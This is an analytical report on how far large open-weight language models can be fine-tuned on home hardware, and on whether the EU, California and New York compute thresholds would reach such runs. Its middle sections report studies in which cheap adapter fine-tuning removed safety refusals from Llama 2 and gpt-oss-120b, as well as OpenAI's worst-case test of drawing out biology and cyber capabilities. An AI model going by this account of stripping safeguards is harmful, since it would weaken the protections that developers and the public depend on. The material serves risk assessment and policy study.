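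NVIDIA puts the limit for adapter training without offloading at 40B parameters on one 32 GB RTX 5090. Offloading raises that limit considerably. By an estimate based on memory alone, a 256 GB desktop could hold the frozen 4-bit weights of a model of around 400B parameters. Training a dense model of that size on one card would be very slow, but training a mixture-of-experts model is more plausible because it does much less arithmetic per token.

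### The larger results and the machines behind them

Yang and Wen claim in their abstract to fine-tune "123B+ models on a single RTX 4090", which is a gaming card. The rest of the machine cannot have been the 256 GB PC, because they give its limit as 90B. At 12 bytes per weight, a 123B model takes almost 1.5 TB. Disk offloading saves 60 to 80% of that, which still leaves 300 to 590 GB in main memory, an amount usually found in high-memory servers.

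Yang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a 72B model on four RTX 4090s. Their machine also had two Xeon server processors and 1.1 TB of main memory, and the model would have needed nearly all of that memory at 15 GB per billion weights. The computing rate they report implies roughly 550 tokens per second, so 10 million tokens would take about five hours.

Adding gaming cards does not reduce the main memory needed, and the cards compete for access to it. On a server with data-centre cards, Yang, Lin and colleagues found that a card received 15.6 GB per second when copying a layer alone, but only 8.7 GB per second when two cards copied at once. Their system reduces the problem by keeping one shared copy of the training state and combining the cards' gradients before sending them back. SlideFormer took about 43 seconds per step for the same amount of work with either four or eight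 cards.

MegaTrain's headline result, a 120B model trained "at full precision" on a single GPU, is even further from home use. The GPU was an H200, a data-centre chip with 141 GB of memory, in a server with 1.5 TB of main memory. Yuan and colleagues conclude that "even commodity hardware can handle hundred-billion-parameter workloads", but the largest model they trained on a gaming card was 14B. They suggest that adding disk storage could one day bring trillion-parameter training to everyday systems, but they have not demonstrated this.

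### Why mixture-of-experts models are a special case

The largest model fine-tuned in any of these reports is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671B weights. The fine-tuning used KTransformers, an open-source project whose developers connected it to LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning program. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes the method and reports the developers' own measurements: about 70 GB of GPU memory, 1.2 to 1.3 TB of main memory, and 40 tokens per second.

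This is adapter training, so DeepSeek's own weights stay frozen. They take up 1.34 TB at 2 bytes each, nearly all of the memory used. Full training with Adam would need at least 8 TB.

KTransformers also divides the work differently from SlideFormer and MegaTrain, which send every layer to the graphics card. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights sit in many separate blocks called experts, and a small part called a router picks a few of them for each token (eight in each mixture-of-experts layer of DeepSeek-V3). The rest of the model, including attention, is comparatively small, and every token passes through it. KTransformers keeps attention on the graphics cards and leaves the experts in main memory, where the CPU does their calculations in both the forward and backward passes.

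This works because such a model needs a great deal of memory but relatively little arithmetic. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion weights that uses only 32 billion of them per token. It has to store all 1 trillion, but it needs only about as much arithmetic as a 32B model. Main memory is cheap enough to buy in that quantity, and a good server processor is just about fast enough for the arithmetic. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on running models with the same software, makes this argument for splitting the work between CPU and GPU. The split also reduces the data sent between them, because for each token and layer the program has to send the CPU only a list of 7,168 numbers and receive a similar list back, instead of moving gigabytes of expert weights to the GPU.

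Training is still fairly slow, taking almost three days for 10 million tokens at 40 tokens per second. The developers report that it raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in an African medical dataset from 58% to 79%. They describe their tests, which used at most 20,000 examples each, as evidence that the system works and not as a basis for general conclusions.

The developers say in their introduction that two to four RTX 4090s and "sufficient CPU memory" are enough. An ordinary RTX 4090 has 24 GB, so 70 GB would take at least three. They ran their evaluation on two cards with 48 GB each and a Xeon server processor. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers*, the project's documentation, lists slower alternatives for processors without the Xeon's special matrix instructions, so a server processor is not required. The need for over a terabyte of main memory is much harder to avoid.

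#### The claim that version 0.6.1 halves the memory

KVCache-AI's later release notes, *KTransformers v0.6.1*, report that fine-tuning uses about half as much main memory as before and runs 6 to 12 times as fast as ZeRO-Offload. If the saving applied to DeepSeek-V3, fine-tuning it would take about 650 GB of main memory, close to the size of its weights at 8 bits each.

It isn't clear that the comparison in the notes applies to DeepSeek-V3. The developers say that results depend on the model, hardware and settings, but the notes don't give any of these for the comparison. The package page for the same version of KTransformers still lists 1.3 TB for DeepSeek-V3. Even half of that, 650 GB, would be more than twice what a well-equipped home PC has.

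LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) lists 500 GB or more of memory as typical for just running a model of this size by the same method. At 4 bits per weight, the 671B model would still take up about 336 GB, so a home machine with 256 GB would have to use fewer bits per weight or keep part of the model on disk.

### Where the boundary lies

The table lists the results by class of machine. The speeds are figures from the systems' own developers or, where marked "estimate", calculations based on those figures.

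| Model | Method | GPU memory | Main memory | Speed | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40B | Adapter, 4-bit weights | 32 GB | Ordinary | Not given | Home PC |
| 70B (example run) | Adapter, 4-bit weights | 2 × 24 GB | Ordinary | Not given | Home PC |
| 14B | All weights, MegaTrain | 24 GB | 251 GB installed | 341 tokens/s | Workstation with a gaming card |
| 24B | All weights, SlideFormer | 24 GB | 256 GB | Over 95% of card's peak | Top-end home PC |
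| 90B | All weights, SlideFormer with disk | 24 GB | 256 GB | About 100 to 150 tokens/s (estimate) | Top-end home PC |
| 123B | All weights, SlideFormer with disk | 24 GB | 300 to 590 GB (estimate) | Not given | High-memory server |
| 72B | All weights, SlideDP | 4 × 24 GB | 1.1 TB | About 550 tokens/s (estimate) | High-memory server |
| 120B | All weights, MegaTrain | 141 GB | 1.5 TB | Not given | Data-centre server |
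| 671B | Adapter, KTransformers | About 70 GB | 1.2 to 1.3 TB | 40 tokens/s | High-memory server |

Most of the larger machines in the table differ from the home PCs in how much main memory they have. Companies also buy large amounts of main memory for databases and other work unrelated to AI. A register of AI chips would not record this memory, nor would a register of gaming cards, if one were created.

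The boundary is also less sharp than the table suggests, because a hobbyist can buy a server, perhaps second-hand, and run it at home. The server would not be consumer hardware, but the difference may matter little for a monitoring scheme, since a single server is still tiny next to the clusters that governments want to watch.

### Larger models and dearer memory

The largest open-weight models are moving further out of reach of home machines, partly because they are growing. Kimi K2 had 1 trillion weights in July 2025. The model card for its successor, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that the company published the full weights on 27 July 2026. A chart in *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* shows DeepSeek with the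 next largest model, at 1.6 trillion.

Compression does not close a gap that large. Moonshot AI already publishes Kimi K3 in a 4-bit format, according to the chip-industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis. At 4 bits per weight, the model is at least 1.4 TB, which is larger than DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits. Even at one bit per weight, it would need 350 GB. The model uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, but the machine still has to store them all.

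Memory in home computers has grown much more slowly than large AI models. Yang and Wen describe the 256 GB that a consumer system can now take as double what the previous generation of memory allowed, while Moonshot AI's largest model nearly tripled in size in a single year.

Price is the other obstacle. Yuan and colleagues put server main memory at roughly $5 to $12 per gigabyte. At those prices, 256 GB costs about $1,300 to $3,100, and the 1.3 TB for DeepSeek-V3 costs about $6,500 to $15,600, not counting the rest of the machine. Main memory has become scarcer and more expensive in 2026, so a buyer today will probably pay more. If prices doubled, the memory for DeepSeek-V3 would cost up to about $31,000.

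That would put off many hobbyists, though not a small company or a well-funded criminal group. It would make no difference to anyone who already owns the memory. High prices also give people a reason to rent a large machine for a few days instead of buying one, which would make them visible to the cloud companies again.

Neither development does much to limit fine-tuning of smaller models. At 4 bits per weight, a 120B mixture-of-experts model fits easily in the main memory of a good desktop, and a 24B or 70B model needs no more memory this year than last. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on gaming cards trail the best models by six to twelve months. This implies that the models a home user can start from improve every year, even if the share of open-weight models that fit on the machine shrinks.

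## What can fine-tuning on this scale change in a model?

Fine-tuning on a home machine can cheaply change how a large model behaves, including which requests it refuses, with little loss of ability. It can also improve the model at tasks it could already partly do. Adding a substantial new skill is much harder, because most of a general-purpose model's knowledge comes from pre-training.

These effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a model knows how common locks work but declines to explain how to pick one. Fine-tuning it to answer changes its behaviour. Fine-tuning it to reason through the mechanism step by step, so that it makes fewer mistakes, draws out a skill it already had. To explain a lock released after its pre-training, the model would need new knowledge. Test scores often don't show which of these changes occurred. When the KTransformers developers raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy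 on African medical questions, the model may have learned some medicine, or only how to answer questions in that format.

### Removing refusals

The clearest low-cost demonstration is still the experiment on Llama 2 Chat by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), which used one GPU and cost under $200. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* reports results for the 70B version, which was the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model kept its general abilities, with its score on the MMLU exam going from 62% to 63% and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 82% to 83%.

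A refusal count measures how often a model declines to answer, but not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. Lermen and colleagues thought models of that generation had limited potential for misuse. They were more concerned that the same method would work on later, more capable models.

They needed a GPU with more memory than a gaming card because they stored the weights at 8 bits, which takes 70 to 80 GB. At 4 bits, the model would have fitted on two gaming cards, as in the example run, so a home user could already have bought the hardware for this result in 2023.

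The same has since been shown for a much newer model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested what an attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while it kept its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers used OpenAI's own training systems, so their result is weaker evidence than the 2023 one of what an outsider would have to pay.

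A good desktop could probably run this step too, with the model's 4-bit weights in main memory. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which needs extra memory to generate answers, but they note that other researchers have removed safeguards with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already fine-tuned. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so designs that resist fine-tuning can only make the process more laborious.

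A missing safeguard is also poor evidence that someone removed it on purpose. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's refusals. For example, someone who fine-tuned a model on recipes could end up with one that answers questions it used to refuse.

### Are adapters a weaker kind of fine-tuning?

Anyone fine-tuning a 70B model on gaming cards alone has to use an adapter. Fine-tuning at home would matter less if adapters could make only shallow changes, but two well-known studies seem to disagree about whether adapters are limited in this way.

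*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each. On small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters learned as much per step as full fine-tuning and reached the same error. Low-rank adapters kept pace for a while and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

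The researchers explain this by comparing how much information an adapter can hold with how much the data contain. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits of information per weight. A typical text dataset contains at most about 1 bit per token for the model to memorise. Both figures are rough, but they can be applied to the example run:

capacity of the adapter: 210 million numbers × 2 bits = 420 million bits

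information in the data: 10 million tokens × 1 bit = 10 million bits

The adapter has about forty times the room it needs.

Reinforcement learning needs even less. When each attempt at a problem earns a single score, the model learns roughly one bit per attempt, however long the answer is. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, or about 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for that 8B model, with 3 million numbers, did as well as full fine-tuning.

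Adapters do fall behind full fine-tuning on very large datasets. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of raw text in the other. By the same arithmetic as before, the adapter in the example run could hold only about a fiftieth of those 20 billion tokens. Thinking Machines accepts that adapters underperform in training of that kind, which resembles pre-training. It also found that very large batches hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and that adapters have to cover all the layers, as Dettmers and colleagues had found for QLoRA. These limits matter little to a home user with a modest dataset.

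The second study asks what else changes in the model. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, examined the weights of models that had learned the same task by each method. A standard mathematical decomposition splits any weight matrix into a ranked list of directions, each with a strength that shows how much it contributes. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions were nearly all slight variations on the original ones. After LoRA, some of the strongest were unlike anything in the original matrix. The researchers call these intruder dimensions. A direction y counts as one if

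max cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the directions in the original matrix. The cosine is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two unrelated ones, and ε is a cut-off that the researchers choose.

Intruder dimensions seem to cause some forgetting. When Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of these dimensions, the model recovered some of its general language ability and lost very little performance on the new task. LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, but with some training settings they forgot more, despite scoring almost the same on the new task. They also did worse than fully fine-tuned models when trained on several tasks one after another.

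Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. Thinking Machines measured how well a model learned what it was training on, while Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the side effects on everything else. Their earlier study also used older and mostly smaller models, up to 7B parameters. Side effects matter to a company that updates one general assistant every month, but much less to somebody who wants a single change, such as a model that no longer refuses, and who can start again from the original weights.

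### Drawing out skills: what OpenAI's worst-case study found

Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, specialist data and a seven-figure GPU budget in US dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

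In biology, scores rose on many tests, most of all on a set of written questions about biological threats. The released model scored about zero on these because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the experts, despite extra training aimed at that weakness. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and the use of a web browser. By that account, greater biological skill explains less of the improvement.

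The cybersecurity results support this reading, because there the model had no refusals to remove. After it trained on 264 practice hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error. In a harder test on simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The model usually failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or giving up on approaches that were working.

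Across both fields, the fine-tuned model mostly scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means a model could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

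OpenAI was judging its own model, and the findings supported a release it wanted to make, although the non-profit SecureBio worked with it on some of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues also say that a determined attacker might do better than they did, because they used fairly small training sets and did not try further pre-training on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Even so, the test was demanding, because few attackers would have comparable staff or software.

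A home machine could not have repeated the whole exercise. If a GPU-hour costs $2, a budget of $1 million buys 500,000 hours. Two gaming cards would need 28 years to supply that many, even if each were as fast as a data-centre chip. The $1 million is the imagined attacker's budget, not the amount spent on the experiments, so the experiments may have used less compute than this. But removing the refusals, the part a home user could most plausibly copy, accounted for much of the gain in biology.

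The results also depend on the base model. Fine-tuning can draw more out of a stronger model, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. A 2026 model fine-tuned for hacking might therefore not do as poorly as gpt-oss did.

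### Why new skills are harder to add

Casper and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training. Research on filtering training data supports this. When developers leave an entire field of science out of the pre-training data, the gap in the model's knowledge tends to persist even if somebody later tampers with the model. But when developers filter out examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, later training easily brings it back. Casper and colleagues caution that the results vary with how developers filter the data.

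The amount of text also limits what fine-tuning can change. The 10 million tokens in the example run could cover a company's product manuals or the rules of an unfamiliar programming language, but could not replace the trillions of tokens from which the base model learned chemistry, programming and English.

Reinforcement learning has a stricter limit, because a starting model that never earns a reward learns nothing, as Thinking Machines notes in passing. Someone training a model on hard problems at home therefore needs either a base model that already solves some of them or worked solutions for the model to imitate.

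Narrow skills are an exception. For example, a speech model can learn to imitate a particular person's voice from recordings, which it could not do before. Speech models are much smaller than large language models, so this takes little hardware.

### Has cheaper fine-tuning made misuse more likely?

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that published models would become more dangerous because fine-tuning was becoming cheaper and it was becoming easier for groups of people to share the cost.

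Chan and colleagues use the example of small groups that already have a motive for a chemical attack. Each group weighs what it hopes to achieve against the difficulty of an attack, which includes learning what to do. Cheaper fine-tuning could make an attack easier by giving the group a model that coaches it. It could also make an attack harder, because governments can use better models to find and stop attackers. Chan and colleagues argue that the first effect is larger, so somewhat more groups would find an attack worthwhile.

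The argument about sharing is that it makes oversight harder. If loose groups of developers can pool their hardware or combine models they have each fine-tuned, far more models will be capable enough to need testing for dangerous abilities. Good testing is slow and expensive, and it is hard to impose on developers who may be anonymous.

Chan and colleagues treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and argue only that hazard will rise, so better defences could still reduce the total harm. They say that the chemical example applies more to future models than to those of 2023. They also see benefits in cheap fine-tuning, which lets academics study how models fail, lets volunteers adapt models to minority languages, and keeps wealthy companies and states from having sole control of AI.

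Since then, the memory needed for fine-tuning has kept falling, much as they expected. The worry about oversight looks justified, because no evaluator is likely to test thousands of altered models one by one. There is also direct evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that researchers have found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks.

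The prediction about attacks is harder to test because outsiders rarely learn which model an attacker used, and an attacker with a fine-tuned model might have done as well with an ordinary one or a search engine. The gpt-oss study is some evidence against the prediction for models of 2025, since a skilled team failed to bring that model up to OpenAI's threshold for helping novices. The prediction could still hold for stronger models, which were the ones that worried Chan and colleagues.

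### Misuse that needs only a running model

Much of the harm small models could do involves no fine-tuning. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates what hardware a person would need to repeat four kinds of real campaign using open models with under 30B parameters.

| Campaign | Real case | Output in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees |
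| Disinformation | A network of automated accounts that posted about Brexit | About 65,000 posts |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, an app from 2019 that made fake nude images | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams in a cloned voice | Spoken replies within seconds |

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, measured how much computation it takes to generate text, images and speech on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and scaled the results up to each campaign. Puri then compared these estimates with the capacity of the V100 and of Apple's M2 Ultra, a chip for desktop computers. US export controls restrict neither chip. For every campaign, one of these chips could handle a large part of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle more than even the highest estimates.

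These are small jobs by AI standards. At 50 to 100 tokens each, the 65,000 posts total 3 to 7 million tokens, which is less text than the example run trains on. Puri also calculates that a single academic experiment in predicting protein structures uses enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much ordinary research.

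The estimates cover only the computation needed to run models. Fine-tuning comes up in one case, where a fraudster might train a speech model on a victim's voice, but Puri left that step out of the calculation because not every such fraud needs it. The study is therefore good evidence that computing power would not limit these campaigns, but it offers little evidence about fine-tuning. It also doesn't show that the campaigns would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30B parameters are good enough, but expects that they soon will be if they aren't already.

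So even a monitoring scheme that caught every fine-tuning run done at home would miss most of these cases. A fraudster whose model refuses to write phishing emails, for example, can download a version that somebody else has already altered.

### How far home models trail the frontier

The danger from a fine-tuned model depends largely on how capable the original was. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by three months on average. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag at four months, which it describes as a slight widening since October 2025.

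| Open-weight models | What was measured | Lag | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size | General capability | 3 months | 2025 |
| Any size | General capability | 4 months | 2026 |
| Any size | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 2026 |
| Able to run on one gaming card | Several general tests | 6 to 12 months | 2025 |

The last row is the most relevant to home users, but is also one of the older estimates. The 2026 figures include models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, which few people can run at home, let alone train. Puri found that among more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, the size needed to reach a given score fell about tenfold in a year, which should help keep the home lag short. Some of that drop may come from developers tuning their models to the tests.

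None of this lets a home machine produce a frontier model. Much of the recent progress at the frontier has come from reasoning models, which developers train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that in early 2025 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic expected to reach the limits of their computing infrastructure within a year or two if they kept expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace. Developing a frontier model also takes more computing than the final training run uses, and most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments.

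DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts at problems. At one bit per attempt, a small adapter has room for everything it learned, and Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce the results. But the machine would still have to process all those attempts. If each were only 1,000 tokens long, they would total 5.3 billion tokens. Training would take more than four years at the 40 tokens per second that KTransformers reaches with DeepSeek-V3, a model of the same size, not counting the time to generate the attempts.

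*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar pattern in the cost of running models. Much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models, while the price of any given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. This fits Sastry and colleagues' argument that regulators can still track the most capable models by monitoring large clusters. But this gives regulators only short notice, since Epoch AI expects most capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

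## How much computing does a fine-tuning run use, and do legal thresholds reach it?

The example run takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, which one gaming card can do in roughly a day. The lowest threshold in the laws and proposals discussed here is more than 2,000 times higher, and most are hundreds of thousands or millions of times higher.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

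training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In the 6ND rule, N is the number of weights that process each token, and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from three pieces of work, each of which takes a multiplication and an addition per weight per token. The forward pass takes 2ND operations. The backward pass takes another 2ND to calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, which the program needs in order to continue to the layer before. It takes a further 2ND to calculate how the error depends on each layer's weights, which the program needs in order to update them. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is minor for short texts.

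The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU's AI Act, give developers the same formula for large dense language models and allow a margin of error of up to 30% in estimates.

With an adapter, the program skips the last of these pieces for the frozen weights, which leaves about 4ND. The adapters' own arithmetic adds less than 1%. Gradient checkpointing puts 2ND back by repeating the forward pass. For the example run, which uses both, the total is

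6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

At an assumed 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second, this takes 84,000 seconds, or about 23 hours. The run uses two cards, but the assumed speed is for one, because each card holds half the layers and is mostly idle while the other computes.

Measured speeds vary considerably around that assumption. Yuan and colleagues measured 341 tokens per second for a 14B model on a 2020 gaming card, which works out to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. Yang and Wen's timings for an RTX 4090 imply two to three times the assumed speed, at least with large batches. The example run could therefore take from about eight hours to nearly two days.

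### Less memory, but not less arithmetic

The methods that fit this run onto two gaming cards cut its memory needs by a factor of about 20 or more, but they did not reduce the number of operations. Quantization leaves the arithmetic unchanged. The adapter removes a third of the operations in full fine-tuning, but checkpointing adds the same number back. Full fine-tuning of the same model on the same text would also take 4.2 × 10^18 operations in a data centre with enough memory to skip checkpointing.

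The run is small because it uses little data. Pre-training the same 70B model on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 1.5 million times as many, entirely because of the larger number of tokens. Fifteen trillion is not unusual, since the European Commission lists small language models trained on 3.3 to 36 trillion tokens.

Memory use and operation count are least closely related in mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its weights per token, so fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^18 operations, less than half the figure for the dense 70B model. The Kimi K2 run would therefore count as the smaller of the two under a FLOP threshold, even though its weights take up 14 times as much memory.

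### How far the run falls below each threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with the strictest thresholds, setting separate limits for new models and for further training of existing ones. The table compares these limits with those in laws and official guidance. The times assume one card running at 5 × 10^13 FLOP per second.

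| Rule | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | Multiple of the example run | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: report any training run and get approval | Proposal | 10^22 | 2,400 | 6 years |
| EU: modifier becomes a provider, lower fallback value | Official guidance | 3.3 × 10^22 | 7,900 | 21 years |
| Draft treaty: ban on fine-tuning | Proposal | 10^23 | 24,000 | 63 years |
| EU: one third of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b | Official guidance | 1.7 × 10^24 | 400,000 | 1,100 years |
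| EU: modifier becomes a provider, higher fallback value | Official guidance | 3.3 × 10^24 | 790,000 | 2,100 years |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | In force | 10^25 | 2.4 million | 6,300 years |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | 24 million | 63,000 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | 24 million | 63,000 years |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 | 24 million | 63,000 years |

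At 5 × 10^13 operations per second, reaching the draft treaty's fine-tuning limit of 10^23 operations would take 2 billion seconds, or 63 years. A faster card would shorten this to 20 to 30 years. Reaching the limit with a 70B model would take about 240 billion tokens, compared with 10 million in the example run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* examines a separate problem for compute governance, the pooling of many small machines into one large run.

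### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

The Act does not specify when somebody who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission sets the threshold for the modification at one third of the compute used to train the original model. Modifiers who do not know that figure and cannot estimate it use a fallback, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally treats a language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose.

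The Commission made the rule relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. The model's size therefore cancels out, and crossing the threshold depends mostly on how much data the modifier used. If a 70B model was pre-trained by its developer on 15 trillion tokens, another party would have to fully fine-tune it on 5 trillion to cross the threshold. With an adapter, the figure would be about 7.5 trillion, because the guidelines let developers leave out recomputation done to save memory. On that basis, the example run would count as only 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Using low-precision arithmetic doesn't lower the count, since the guidelines count every operation equally.

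Crossing the threshold would not by itself make a private hobbyist a provider. The duties apply to people who place a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. The duties also cover only the modification, so a new provider would not have to document the original model from scratch.

Compute is only an indicator, however. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Removing the refusals from a powerful model takes almost no compute but might well change its systemic risk. The guidelines are not binding and allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could try to treat the publisher of a model modified this way as a provider. It gives little sign of wanting to, as it expects few current modifications to meet the one-third criterion and describes the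 rule as mainly forward-looking.

The guidelines justify the new duties partly on the grounds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider is responsible for foreseeing how smaller modifications will change it, and that its risk assessment should cover the possibility of fine-tuning that uses little computing.

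### Would California's law cover a home fine-tuner?

California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, adds together the computing used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company published the weights of a model trained above that threshold and somebody fine-tuned it at home, the modified model would therefore still be a "frontier model".

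Even so, on the plain meaning of the definition, the home user would not be a "frontier developer". The definition requires that the person has trained a frontier model, or started to, and fine-tuning is a form of training. But it also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. The home user has used about 4 × 10^18 operations, and the company used the rest.

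The opposite reading is arguable but makes less sense. It relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the technical specification for a frontier model, and that specification includes the original training run in the compute total. If that run counted towards the total of anyone who modified the model, a single day's fine-tuning would make a hobbyist a frontier developer, and the phrase "the person has used" would have almost no effect. The counting rule makes more sense as a way to stop a company from dividing its own training into stages to stay under the threshold.

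The legislature's stated aims also support the narrower reading. In its findings, the legislature says the law should alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It accepts that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and says new legislation may then be necessary. The law also requires a yearly review of its definitions, so that "frontier developer" continues to mean developers who are themselves at the frontier.

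For now, the case is probably hypothetical. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model discussed earlier, uses 104 billion weights per token. By the 6ND rule, reaching 10^26 FLOP would have required about 160 trillion training tokens, more than four times the largest number in the Commission's examples.

Even on the broader reading, a home user's duties would be light. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a basic report only when they make a model available to others, and they have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

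These duties would not reveal the run either, because they do not involve registering it or inspecting the computer. The state would depend on what the person disclosed, though it might also learn of the model if the person posted it online or a member of the public reported a serious incident. The legislature seems aware of this difficulty, because the yearly review has to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

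### New York's register

New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California's law and a very similar definition. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it also adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and it covers a person who trains a frontier model using that much compute. The argument about whose compute counts is therefore much the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Someone who changes the weights does slightly more than that, so the explanation does not quite settle whether they are a frontier developer.

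Unlike California, New York will keep a register of frontier developers, but only large ones have to register, and the revenue test is again $500 million. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 and that developers will have 72 hours to report critical incidents. A home user would not appear in the register even if a court decided that fine-tuning a frontier model made them a frontier developer.

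### Earlier American proposals

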